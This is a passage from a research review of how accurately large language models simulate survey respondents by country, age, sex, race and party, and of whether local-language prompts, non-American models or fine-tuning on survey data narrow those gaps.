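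Pooling questions can hide such errors. Across all countries and questions, Qwen's averages had a correlation of 0.82 with the real ones, compared with 0.44 for the typical single question. The pooled figure is high mainly because some questions have scales up to 10 and others only up to 4 or 5, so both real and simulated averages are higher for the first kind. Qwen scored well on this measure even though it ranked countries backwards on a quarter of the questions.

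### Individual Europeans

The match between simulated and real individuals was close to zero, with a typical correlation of at most 0.028 for either model. For comparison, Wang fitted a regression that used only age, sex, years of education, household income and left-right position, and it reached a correlation of 0.210. This is also weak, explaining about 4% of the differences between people, but 0.028 explains less than 0.1%. The regression had the advantage of learning from the real answers.

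When Wang ran the same simulation twice, about 95% of the variation between simulated people in a country was random, so the persona had hardly any influence on which person gave which answer. Labelling the scales also helped here, raising the correlation on the 22 questions from 0.010 to 0.079, but this is still far below the regression's correlation.

Suchecki and Florès's results suggest that larger models probably do better. More information about each person might also help. Wang cites *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals* (2024), in which Park and colleagues simulated people using long interviews or survey answers from each person. The simulations matched people's answers 82% to 86% as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. However, *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that richer personas fail to produce accurate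 simulations of individuals.

Accuracy on a country's averages did not help predict accuracy on its individual people either. Across the thirty countries, the two measures had a correlation of −0.21, which is too weak to distinguish from zero. Of the 435 pairs of countries, 232 were in opposite orders on the two measures, so using one measure to guess which country ranked higher on the other would have been no better than chance. The correlations for individuals were so low that much of the ranking of countries on that measure must be noise, and a better model might produce a clearer relationship.

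### Bias that changes with the topic

In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, Boelaert and colleagues found that models did not consistently resemble any group, because their bias varied randomly between topics. According to Wang, the study covers five countries and four questions from the World Values Survey. When the researchers told a model to answer as different social groups, it gave nearly the same distribution of answers for all of them. They call this "machine bias" to distinguish it from a bias towards particular kinds of people. They reject the usual account, which is that models absorb the opinions of the people who write most of the internet and so should simulate those people best on nearly every subject.

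Wang's results partly fit this account, because individual accuracy depended more on the question than on the country. But machine bias alone would not explain why the worldwide average was closer to most developing countries than DeepSeek-R1 was. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) also found persistent inequality between countries in simulated values from the World Values Survey, and confirmed the main patterns with the International Social Survey Programme, which covers different topics.

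Both kinds of bias can exist at once. Random errors shrink when a study averages over many questions. If the errors are independent, averaging over n questions divides their typical size by √n, or by 12 for Liu and colleagues' 144 questions. A modest tilt towards rich countries could then become visible, although random error would hide it on any one topic. With one question, as in Qu and Wang's comparison of six countries, or even with four, random error may well determine which country ranks first.

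## Differences in accuracy by age, sex, race, class and education

A model that simulates a country fairly well overall can still do much worse on some of its people. Both of the studies behind the claim about English-speaking and two-party countries also compared groups within a country. Among Americans, Qu and Wang found that kappa on their question about the environment and economic growth was slightly higher for men than for women. It was also higher for older people, White respondents and those of "other" ethnicity, the upper and middle classes, and people with a university education. When Qi, Lyu and Luo simulated votes, agreement was lowest for people aged 18 to 30 and rose with age in both the United States and Germany.

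Neither study discusses sampling error, which could explain some of these differences. If kappa is 0.24 and chance agreement is 0.50, the 95% confidence interval for a group of 200 people extends roughly 0.13 either side of the estimate. Even with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, a gap of 0.08 could be due to chance. The slight advantage for men is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, and the result for "other" ethnicities is weaker still because that category probably contains few people.

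Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) overstate these results in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* when they cite Qu and Wang as showing that models best predict "educated, upper-class, liberal, white American males". Qu and Wang compared one trait at a time, on a single question, and did not compare liberals with conservatives.

### Older people in default opinions and in personas

The results on age seem to contradict Santurkar and colleagues, who report that all nine of their models represented people aged 65 and over poorly. Qu and Wang suggest that the models may differ. A more basic difference is that Santurkar and colleagues' finding concerns the opinions models express by default, while the other two studies stated each person's age in the prompt and checked whether the model's answer was right.

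Santurkar and colleagues also told models to answer as members of 22 groups, defined by region, education, sex, ideology, income, party, race and religion. None of the groups was defined by age, so their study has no result on age that the persona studies could contradict.

The default age gap was also very small. The table shows scores for two OpenAI models. The older, davinci, was trained only to predict text, while text-davinci-003 was also trained using human feedback.

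| Default score for | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 18 to 29 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| People aged 65 and over | 0.770 | 0.698 |
| People who did not finish high school | 0.801 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduates | 0.775 | 0.716 |

For davinci, the age gap of 0.025 is less than a tenth of a step on a four-option scale. The gap almost disappears for text-davinci-003, which of the nine models is the most closely related to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model both persona studies used. The gap was larger in the four models trained without human feedback (0.024 to 0.028) than in OpenAI's feedback-trained models (0 to 0.012), so it can't be mainly due to the scarcity of people over 65 that Santurkar and colleagues note in OpenAI's feedback process.

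A likelier reason is that models with evenly split answers seem closest to divided groups, which is how Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues explained other group differences. Suppose that young people split 50 to 50 on a yes-or-no question and older people 80 to 20. A model that always splits evenly scores 1.00 for the young and 0.70 for the old on Santurkar and colleagues' measure. A model that gives every simulated respondent the majority answer of their age group has an agreement score of 0.50 for the young and 0.80 for the old. The same difference in unity makes older people look badly represented in one study and well simulated in the other. Someone would still have to check whether older Americans were more united on these questions.

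Which education group a model simulates best depends on how developers trained it. By default, davinci was closest to people who had not finished high school, while text-davinci-003, which was trained on human feedback, was closest to postgraduates. Naming the group in the prompt did not change this. On 500 contentious questions, where a higher score means a closer match, davinci scored 0.877 when told to answer as someone who had not finished high school and 0.853 as a college graduate, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.732 and 0.742. Qu and Wang's finding that graduates are simulated more accurately fits text-davinci-003 but does not hold for all language models.

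### Groups that any method would predict better

Some groups may be easier to simulate because their members are easier to predict. Older voters tend to have firmer party ties, and Qi, Lyu and Luo's American personas included the voter's party. In Argyle and colleagues' study, GPT-3's agreement scores for 2016 were 0.97 for strong partisans, 0.74 for weak partisans and 0.62 for independents. As a hypothetical example, if older voters were 50% strong partisans, 30% weak partisans and 20% independents, and young voters were 30%, 35% and 35%, GPT-3 would match 83% of the older voters and 77% of the young, even with accuracy in each category that did not vary by age.

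In Germany, accuracy may differ by age only because it differs by party. Older Germans vote more for the CDU/CSU and the SPD, which GPT-3.5-Turbo predicted well. Younger Germans more often choose the Greens, the Left or the FDP, which it predicted badly.

A similar explanation could apply to Qu and Wang's results on class and education. Nearly all of the accuracy in those results seems to come from the five environmental items, and people with more education tend to hold more consistent opinions. Donations and memberships therefore probably predict graduates' answers better than those of people who left school early, so any method that used this information would do better on graduates.

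Scoring a statistical benchmark like Ahnert and colleagues' separately for each group could distinguish between these explanations. If the benchmark also did ten points worse on young people than on old people, the young would simply be harder to predict. If it did equally well on both, the language model would be failing to use available information about the young.

This comparison by age, sex, race, class or education seems to be missing from the literature. Shor and colleagues come fairly close. They scored about thirty models on 30 policy questions against a rule that gives everybody the most common answer:

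reduction in error = (errors of the rule − errors of the model) / errors of the rule

The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, scored 0.35, meaning it made about a third fewer errors than the rule. But the paper reports this measure only for all respondents together. A simple rule is also easier to beat than a fitted statistical model.

Demographic facts also limit how accurately any method can predict individual answers. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) found that individual answers to an American health survey remained hard to predict even after the researchers had corrected the population estimates. Neither a language model nor a regression can distinguish people with the same demographic profile if it has only those facts. Both will therefore score low on a group whose members differ a lot in ways the persona omits.

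Accuracy can differ more between questions than between groups. In *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025), a small Llama model predicted answers to an employment survey of 3,025 people. It beat random guessing on job satisfaction in every subgroup, but did worse than guessing on stress across all the demographic categories. Its predictions correctly reflected that most people report high satisfaction, but were wrong about the usual level of stress. A ranking of groups based on one question, such as Qu and Wang's, may not hold for another.

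### Loneliness among younger and older Europeans

Comparing group averages avoids the problem of predictability, because a model can get a group's average right even if individual members' answers are hard to predict. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) compares group averages from three recent models with those of real people in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. The real answers came from a late-2022 EU survey that asked how often people lacked companionship, felt left out or felt isolated. The three answers add up to a score from 3 to 9, with higher scores meaning more loneliness.

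The persona gave only the country, the date and an age group, either 18 to 34 or 65 and over. The researchers collected 50 answers for each of three prompt wordings. The table shows the older group's average minus the younger group's, so a negative number means the younger group is lonelier.

| | Real respondents | Mistral Small 4 | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | −1.00 | 0.93 | −0.23 | −0.93 |
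| Italy | −0.89 | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.86 |
| Poland | −1.10 | 1.37 | 0.39 | −0.63 |
| Sweden | −1.30 | 0.03 | −0.47 | −0.74 |

Young people were lonelier than older people in all four countries, but Mistral's model simulated older people as clearly lonelier in three of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra did so in two. Both models overestimated older people's loneliness in every country, by 0.6 to 2.0 points, while their averages for young people were off by at most about half a point.

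So older people can be the worse-simulated group even when the persona states their age. Distinguishing default opinions from persona answers resolves the apparent contradiction with Santurkar and colleagues, but it doesn't mean that personas of older people are generally accurate. Accuracy also depends on the topic. Older people's votes may be easy to predict from their party, while a question about loneliness may lead the model to apply the stereotype of the lonely pensioner. Li, Rettinger and Beyer consider this stereotype a possible cause of the error, but their study design can't confirm it.

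DeepSeek's model got the direction of the difference between young and old right in every country, but partly because its errors cancelled out. In France, the real averages were 5.05 for the young and 4.06 for the old, while the simulated averages were 4.34 and 3.40. Both were about 0.7 points too low, so the simulated gap of 0.94 was close to the real gap of 0.99.

Stating the age in a persona mostly didn't help the models predict the two age groups' average scores. Guessing the same number for both groups, anywhere between the two real averages, gives an average error of half the gap. The age-specific personas beat this in only one of the twelve combinations of model and country. The models did much better when the researchers used no persona and asked them to estimate how scores were distributed in each age group. They then beat the single number in eleven of the twelve combinations, and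 GPT-5.6 Terra came within 0.05 points of the real age gap in France and Italy.

The same model gave a good estimate when prompted for one directly, so a lack of information about older people can't fully explain the errors. However, the two prompts also called for different kinds of output, and the survey may have been in the training data, which would especially help a direct estimate.

Some of the groups were small. The Polish sample had 98 people aged 65 and over, and the confidence interval for the Polish gap runs from −1.63 to −0.57. This is enough to conclude that young Poles were lonelier than older Poles, but not that the gap was larger in Poland than in Italy. In a second sample from online panels, the French gap was half as large. GPT-5.6 Terra's results also depended heavily on the prompt wording, with its Swedish gap ranging from −1.70 to 0.90 across the three versions.

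Other recent work disagrees about which age groups are simulated worst. Information Matters' *Simulating Social Perceptions with LLMs* (2026) lists people over 75 among the underrepresented groups, along with rural, self-employed and lower-to-middle-income people. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) tested a simulator trained on a small pilot survey and found nearly the same average error in three age groups between 20 and 69 (0.60 to 0.63), and for men and women (0.62 and 0.60). Its scores for small groups are imprecise. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the 215 conservatives scored 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.65.

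### Race, sex and party among Americans

Shor and colleagues provide the most detailed figures by race and sex. They simulated 17,673 respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, and compared real and simulated support for each of the 30 policies. The subgroup results are for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| | Respondents | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 10.3 |
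| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 |
| White independents | 3,803 | 16.5 |
| Black independents | 514 | 18.9 |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 |

The error for everyone combined is smaller than the error for any of the groups because errors in different groups partly cancel. Shor and colleagues conclude that models do much worse on less common groups, and give Black Republicans as their example. Their figures don't support this example, since the error for White Republicans was slightly larger. Party makes far more difference than race in these figures. Nearly all the models they tested, including newer ones such as GPT-5 mini, had larger typical errors for Republicans than for Democrats.

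The survey included only 121 Black Republicans, so its estimate of their support for a policy could be off by about nine points either way. That is too imprecise to show whether the model simulates them better or worse than White Republicans. The sample of Black Democrats is large enough to make their four-point disadvantage in accuracy more credible.

The errors were also larger for women than for men within each party, by 1.5 points among Democrats, 0.3 among independents and 3.5 among Republicans. This agrees with Qu and Wang's result for the same family of models, but the differences are small compared with the effect of reordering the facts in the prompt. When Shor and colleagues put the same facts about 200 people in 100 random orders, simulated support for a policy differed by 6 to 20 points between the highest and lowest runs.

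### Uniform groups and outsiders' views

Even when a group's average is right, its simulated members may all give much the same answer. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, call this flattening and attribute it to training, which rewards a model for producing the most likely words. The model therefore repeats the most common view in a group and underrepresents the others.

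They also argue that models may reproduce outsiders' views of a group, because training text seldom states who wrote it. Text that mentions "a blind person" may be by a blind writer, but may just as well be by a sighted one. A model told to answer as a blind person could draw on either.

To test both ideas, the researchers recruited 3,200 people online and covered 16 American identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they thought a member would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, each gave 100 answers too. The participants and models wrote free-form answers about what it is like to belong to the group and about political issues such as immigration. Some also rephrased text more positively or judged whether messages were offensive.

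The researchers then used six measures of similarity to check whether each model's answers were closer to those of members or outsiders. For three of the identities, the table shows how often the models' answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders. There are twice as many comparisons for political issues because each group answered two such questions.

| Identity | Life as a member of the group | Political issues |
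|---|---|---|
| White people | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| People with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary people | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

On political issues, the models also resembled outsiders in just over half the comparisons for women and for Generation Z (people aged 18 to 26). For example, when GPT-4 discussed immigration as a person with impaired vision, it focused on being unable to see pictures of the border. The researchers found no such effect on more constrained tasks, such as judging offensive messages, which suggests the problem may be less serious in ordinary multiple-choice surveys.

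Flattening was more widespread, with all four models giving less varied answers than real members of the groups on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 tended to fall into only three. When asked about life as a non-binary person, the models often described people ignoring their pronouns, while real participants disagreed with one another about pronouns and about who counts as non-binary.

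The evidence for flattening is stronger than the evidence that models reflect outsiders' views. The six measures all score the same answers, so the 27 results out of 48 amount to far fewer than 27 separate findings. The two effects may also be hard to separate. Outsiders who imitate a group probably describe its typical member, so a model that gives typical answers will resemble them even if it didn't learn those answers from outsiders.

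Flattening also distorts comparisons of accuracy between groups, because it favours groups whose members agree. Models can also fail to distinguish between groups. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that models tended to keep the same viewpoint when the demographic facts in the prompt changed. Having the model first write out a range of opinions made its answers more diverse, but the model still had difficulty simulating people accurately.

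Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tried two remedies. Replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the simulated answers closer to those of real Black participants, though names helped less for White identities. Making GPT-4's output more random increased its variety, but on most measures the text became incoherent before it was as varied as the human answers.

Adding earlier survey answers to the persona may work better. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, simulated respondents given such answers varied more on all four scales than those given only demographic facts. They were also the only ones to reproduce effects that depended on three characteristics at once.

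## Tests of prompt language, Chinese models and training on survey data

If language models simulate Americans best because most of their training text is in English, the gap between countries should narrow when researchers prompt in the local language, use models built outside the United States, or train models further on local text or surveys. Researchers have tried all three. The results support this explanation only if poorly simulated countries improve more than well simulated ones, since equal gains would leave the gap unchanged.

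### Prompts in a country's own language

The best evidence that prompting in the local language helps comes from Liu and colleagues. They had their eight models estimate each country's percentages on World Values Survey questions, both in English and in the language of the local questionnaire. The test covered ten countries and eight languages, with three kinds of prompt: one with no persona, one that told the model to pretend to be from the country, and one that also gave five real results from that country as examples. The local language brought the estimates closer to the real percentages in over 82% of the 240 comparisons, one for each combination of model, country and kind of prompt.

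That count treats all gains alike, however small. For example, it includes as a success GPT-5's result when answering as a German, which was 0.9129 in English and 0.9130 in German. The table gives the eight models' average score for six of the countries, using the prompt that names the country but gives no examples.

| | English prompt | Local-language prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 0.815 | 0.840 | 0.025 |
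| China | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.024 |
| Japan | 0.853 | 0.873 | 0.021 |
| Germany | 0.861 | 0.877 | 0.016 |
| Brazil | 0.871 | 0.879 | 0.008 |
| Chile | 0.891 | 0.894 | 0.003 |

A gain of 0.024 equals seven people in a hundred moving one step on a four-option question. Still, the gains are largest for Vietnam and China, which had the lowest scores, and smallest for Chile, which had the highest. The gap between Chile and Vietnam shrank from 0.077 to 0.055, as the English-text explanation predicts. Liu and colleagues think Spanish prompts helped less because many countries share the language, so the model may give the average opinion of Spanish speakers. Some of the gains may also come from the wording, since the translated questions are the ones respondents answered.

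In tests on simulated individuals, prompting in the respondents' own language has mostly not improved accuracy reliably. Qi, Huang and colleagues repeated their simulation of Chinese respondents with prompts in Chinese. Accuracy improved for most models on one of the five questions and for two models on another, but not consistently on the other three. In *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* (2025), Spanish prompts made some models more accurate and others less. Native-language prompts also did not reliably improve von der Heyde and colleagues' forecasts of the European elections.

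These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues because the tasks differ. Suppose half of a country agrees with a statement, and a model estimates 60% in English and 55% in the local language. The local-language estimate is closer, but a model that has to give each simulated respondent a single answer may well choose "agree" in both languages. Changing the language also tends to shift everybody's answers in the same direction, so it does little to help a model distinguish one Chinese respondent from another.

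The model must also know the language well enough for a prompt in it to help. Liu and colleagues told Qwen2.5 models to answer as Chinese people and found that a Chinese prompt raised the largest version's score by 0.03 and lowered the smallest version's by 0.02. Jian, Mou and colleagues tested Chinese, Arabic and Spanish prompts with eight models in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*. Accuracy generally rose, but fell for the Llama 3 models in Arabic and for a small Qwen model in Spanish. With half of the models, the gains went mainly to some language groups, so the inequality in accuracy shifted between countries without shrinking.

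Jian and colleagues' most striking example is a question about whether freedom or security matters more. In Jordan, 90% of respondents chose security, while 70% of Americans chose freedom. Qwen2.5-72B put all its probability on freedom when the prompt described a Jordanian in English, but 79% on security when the prompt was in Arabic. They picked Jordan because its answers differ sharply from American ones, so this is probably close to the largest effect to expect from changing the prompt's language.

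*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) tested models on 30 everyday situations in the local languages of 16 societies. Even in those languages, every model estimated less variation between societies than a survey had measured.

### Chinese models and Chinese opinion

Qi, Huang and colleagues compared models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3. They used the surveys and personas described earlier. Only the American personas include a party and an ideology. The table gives agreement scores where the published figures allow it.

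| Issue | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion (US) | Should the law permit it? | DeepSeek-V3 0.53, Llama 3.3 0.46, Qwen2.5 0.41, GPT-4o 0.38 |
| Immigration, gun control, climate change, services for same-sex couples (US) | One question each | DeepSeek-V3 similar to the others |
| Capitalism (China) | Do rich people deserve better medical services? | Qwen2.5 0.54, DeepSeek-V3 0.36, Llama 3.3 0.32, GPT-4o 0.30 |
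| Foreign aid (China) | Is the state obliged to provide it? | DeepSeek-V3 ahead by 0.01 |
| Individualism (China) | Is art good if people like it? | DeepSeek-V3 ahead by 0.01 |
| Traditionalism (China) | Should children's basic education use the Chinese classics? | DeepSeek-V3 similar to the others |
| Free market (China) | Should the state set the minimum wage? | DeepSeek-V3 similar to the others |

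DeepSeek-R1 is missing from the table because 57% of its replies to the American questions and 48% of its replies to the Chinese ones were unusable. It writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it often reached the length limit before choosing an option. On some Chinese questions, it praised the government's policies without choosing an option.

Both Chinese models beat both American ones only on the question about medical services, and Qwen2.5's large lead there is misleading. It gave the same answer for all but one of the 878 low-income respondents. About 55% of them had given that answer, so its agreement score was 0.55, but its kappa was practically zero. Qi, Huang and colleagues conclude that Qwen2.5 does not represent poorer Chinese people any more fairly than the other models do. They also report that DeepSeek-V3 did badly on people without a college degree. That finding is doubtful,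 because DeepSeek-V3's published scores by education are identical to Llama 3.3's to four decimal places and don't average out to its overall score.

On abortion, a model's country of origin did not determine which party it simulated better. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and the American model Llama 3.3 matched about 60 to 65% of Democrats but only 33 to 40% of Republicans. Qwen2.5, which is Chinese, and GPT-4o, which is American, matched 53 to 60% of Republicans but only 22 to 33% of Democrats.

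This seems to conflict with the later seven-model study by Qi and co-authors, which found that the developers' cultural background made a significant difference to accuracy. But that doesn't necessarily mean that models are more accurate about their developers' own countries. Models from different countries also differ in size, age and safety training, and Chinese developers use a lot of English text too. The Korean model EXAONE had no clear advantage on the national results of the South Korean elections either.

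Liu and colleagues' results are similar. With a persona and a prompt in Chinese, GPT-5 matched China best (0.898), ahead of the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 (0.883), DeepSeek-V3 (0.873) and Qwen2.5 (0.863). Chinese models as a group are also no more consistent in accuracy across countries. Of the nine models that Jian and colleagues tested, two Chinese ones, ChatGLM3-6B and Qwen2.5-72B, had the smallest and the largest variation in accuracy between countries, respectively.

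A third Chinese model, GLM-4-9B, had the highest average accuracy of the nine, but on more than half of the questions its simulated Iraqis answered more like real Americans than like real Iraqis. For instance, over 95% of Iraqis and about 60% of Americans trust their family completely, but the model estimated about 40% for both. Jian and colleagues interpret this pattern as a pull towards American values. On the family question, though, a model that spreads its answers too evenly would also be closer to the Americans, because their answers are more divided.

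### Extra training in other languages

Jian and colleagues also tested the English-text explanation more directly. They compared the original Llama 2 with versions further trained on a mix of English and one other language (Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish). All the models had the same instruction training.

Adding text in a country's language raised average accuracy slightly for all six language groups, but not in every country. For Arabic, the average gain was about 1.6%, or roughly 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the change ranged from −1.2% for Jordan to 3.4% for Morocco. The test used a small model that had already learned mostly from English, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect. A model trained mainly on Arabic from the start might do better.

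### How a model learns to output a distribution of answers

Researchers can also train a model on survey results themselves. When the World Values Survey asked people in Andorra how interested they were in politics, 15.2% answered "very", 29.0% "somewhat", 28.3% "not very" and 27.5% "not at all". Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained seven models on thousands of such results. The training program repeats four steps:

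1. It writes a prompt that names the country, asks the question, lists the options as A to D, and stops where the letter of the answer should come.
2. The model computes a score for every possible next word. The program keeps only the scores z of the four letters and turns them into shares that add up to 1.
3. The program measures how far these shares are from the real ones.
4. It adjusts the model slightly to reduce that distance, and moves on to the next result.

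The formulas for the second and third steps are:

model share of option i = exp(zᵢ) / sum of exp(z) over all options

distance = sum over all options of real share × ln(real share / model share)

The distance, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is 0 if the shares match. Suppose the scores for Andorra are 2, 1, 0 and 0. The model's shares are then 61, 22, 8 and 8%, and the distance is 0.54. The adjustment to each option's score is proportional to the real share minus the model's share. It lowers A's score strongly, because the model's 61% is far above the real 15%, and raises the scores of C and D.

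A model trained to predict only the most common answer would predict "somewhat interested" for everybody in Andorra. If the target is instead the full distribution of answers, the model loses accuracy whenever it gives too little probability to an answer that many people choose.

### Unseen countries and unseen questions

Cao and colleagues trained models on 150 survey questions in 46 countries and held back other questions and countries for testing. The table shows two versions of Llama 3 8B. The base version was trained only to predict text, and the instruct version was also trained to follow instructions. A score of 1 means the simulated and real distributions are identical.

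| | Instruct, before | Instruct, after | Base, before | Base, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen questions, countries used in training | 0.585 | 0.777 | 0.749 | 0.770 |
| Unseen African countries, questions used in training | 0.650 | 0.881 | 0.768 | 0.858 |
| Both unseen | 0.589 | 0.783 | 0.759 | 0.773 |

The gains are larger for unseen countries than for unseen questions, which makes sense because a model trained on 46 countries' answers to a question has a good starting point for the 47th. The base version gains only 0.01 to 0.02 on unseen questions. The instruct version gains far more, probably because its answers were much too concentrated on one option before training on survey data, and the training corrected this regardless of the question.

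Most of the instruct version's improvement did not depend on the country named in the prompt. When Cao and colleagues replaced that country with a random one, the trained model scored 0.786 on average, compared with 0.823 for the right country and 0.613 before training. The instruct version therefore kept about 80% of its gain with the wrong country, and the base version kept about half. These figures somewhat understate what the models learned about particular countries, because a random replacement is sometimes a similar country.

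Training also didn't clearly close a gap between African countries and those used in training. On unseen questions, the instruct version did equally well on both groups, before and after training. On a second measure, which takes the order of the options into account, the average error before training was 0.126 for African countries and 0.130 for the training countries. After training, it was 0.080 and 0.073, so it fell slightly less for African countries. These results don't test whether models simulate Western countries better, because the 46 training countries include poor and non-Western ones. All the models, trained or not, also gave answers that varied less between countries than those of real survey respondents.

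In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of training on American groups, such as Southerners or college graduates. They trained four models on 3,229 Pew Research Center questions and tested them on other Pew questions and on the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

On unseen topics, the average distance from the real answers fell by 32 to 40%, based on the published distances, though Suh and colleagues give the range as 32 to 46%. For Llama 3 70B, it fell from 0.138 to 0.094, compared with a distance of 0.031 between two samples of real people. On the General Social Survey, the average distance fell by 39 to 42%.

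Training Llama 2 7B on survey data closed about 47% of the gap between the model and a second human sample for the 22 groups in the training data, and about 45% for age groups, which were not in that data. The trained model's answers also depended on the group named in the prompt. Its errors grew when the prompt gave the wrong level of education, and grew more the further that level was from the correct one. The untrained model showed no such pattern.

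Suh and colleagues tested only the United States, and their success could even widen the American advantage. The United States has many public polls with results broken down by group, so developers who train on whatever polls are available would improve American simulations first.

### Higher accuracy and less variety

Training on survey data can also make a simulated country more accurate but less realistic. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) trained models on individual answers to the World Values Survey from twelve countries and tested them on six unseen questions. The personas included religion, trust in others and general values. The table shows results for a method that trains the model to prefer whichever of two answers to a question fits the persona. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the simulated answers within a country, divided by that of the real answers.

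| | Answers right | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B, before survey training | 49.7% | 0.64 |
| Tulu 3 70B, after | 57.9% | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, before | 38.4% | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, after | 53.0% | 0.62 |
| Always the most common answer to the question | 52.6% | 0 |
| Always the most common answer in the country | 63.2% | 0 |

Before training on survey data, no model clearly beat a baseline that predicts the same answer for everyone worldwide. GPT-4o matched this baseline at 52.8%, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 51.0% and Claude Opus 4 scored 48.2%. Training improved accuracy by 8 to 15 points, but even the best model scored below a baseline that predicts each country's most common answer, which is calculated from the test answers. The gains were on unseen questions, but all twelve countries were in the training data, so the results don't show whether training helps with other countries.

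The loss of variety differed widely between countries. In the most accurate model, simulated answers kept 70 to 87% of the real spread in Western countries but 11% in Nigeria, where almost all simulated people gave the same answer. Some loss is normal, since any method that picks the most likely answer for each person will produce too little variety. The loss may have been greater in Nigeria because the persona predicts answers less well there. Making the output more random did not restore the variety.

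Ziaei also followed Llama 3.1 70B through its ordinary training, before any training on survey data. The model's answers were slightly too varied at first, with 1.22 times the real spread. The first round of instruction training cut the spread to 0.59 times the real one and raised accuracy by only 0.9 points. A gap in variety between Western and other countries also opened during training, although the much smaller Qwen model showed little of it at any stage. So at least some of the inequality may come from how developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, rather than from how much English it has read.

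### Using answers that a country has already given

Another approach puts real survey answers in the prompt without changing the model. Jian and colleagues added the real results of three related questions for the same kind of person in the same country. This raised accuracy for nearly all models and made it more even across countries. For GLM-4-9B, the standard deviation across countries divided by the mean fell from 0.049 to 0.026.

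Liu and colleagues' results fit this. With an English prompt that named the country, the average score was 0.836 for China and 0.861 for Germany. After they added five real results from each country, China scored 0.860 and Germany 0.858. Germany led again when they also translated the prompts, because the German prompts helped more than the Chinese ones.

In their Taiwanese study, Ku and colleagues used a version for individuals that they call cross-survey transfer. Before running any tests, they chose 28 questions whose answers would be included in the model's prompt and 14 for it to predict. Each of the 14 was related to at least one of the 28. For example, a question about trust in political parties was related to questions about trust in other institutions. The prompt also contained basic facts about the person and the overall distribution of answers to each question.

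The earlier answers were much more useful for prediction than demographic facts. A regression that used only the facts was right 47.0% of the time, hardly better than always giving the most common answer. A random forest that also used the 28 earlier answers, trained on about 960 other respondents, was right 58.3% of the time. The best language model, Qwen3.5, reached 52.1% without such training, although its prompt included distributions that showed the most common answers.

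The method did badly on the question where Taiwan is most distinctive, whether it should be independent or unify with China. The language models were right 23% of the time and the random forest 56%. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models evasive about this subject. They attribute Qwen3.5's first place to its Chinese training text, but OpenAI's gpt-oss was only 0.8 points behind, which could be chance. The study had no American survey for comparison, so it can't show whether the method narrows the gap between countries.

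Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, compared ten countries. They turned real respondents' World Values Survey answers about religion, authority, family and similar subjects into short descriptions, and had models answer other questions as these people. The models' average answers were closer to the real national averages than when the personas were based on age, sex and education. The improvement was largest for countries that the models had simulated badly, such as Ghana.

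The answers still varied too little, so Abels and colleagues flattened the model's probabilities to make them more varied. Flattening alone would also pull the average answer towards the middle of the scale, so their formula then shifts the probabilities to restore the original average.

These methods work only where a good survey already exists. They reduce the gap in accuracy between countries because the prompt supplies local information that the model lacks, so they are more useful for adding questions to an existing survey than for simulating opinion in a country that has no survey.

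### The gap in newer models

Newer models are more accurate on average, but whether the gap has narrowed depends on the countries and the prompt. The table shows how far Germany is ahead of China and Vietnam in Liu and colleagues' scores for three generations of OpenAI models, all prompted in English.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over China, no persona | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0.048 |
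| Lead over China, prompt names the country | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.018 |
| Lead over Vietnam, no persona | −0.003 | 0.029 | 0.072 |
| Lead over Vietnam, prompt names the country | 0.022 | 0.050 | 0.079 |

With GPT-5, naming the country removes most of China's disadvantage. But Germany's lead over Vietnam has grown with each model generation, because Vietnamese scores improved less than German ones.

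Abels and colleagues' tests from May 2026 included GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 3 models. With ordinary prompts, these models still simulated Britain better than Ghana and other less familiar countries. Larger models were not clearly better when the prompt only named the country, but they tended to make better use of detailed personas.

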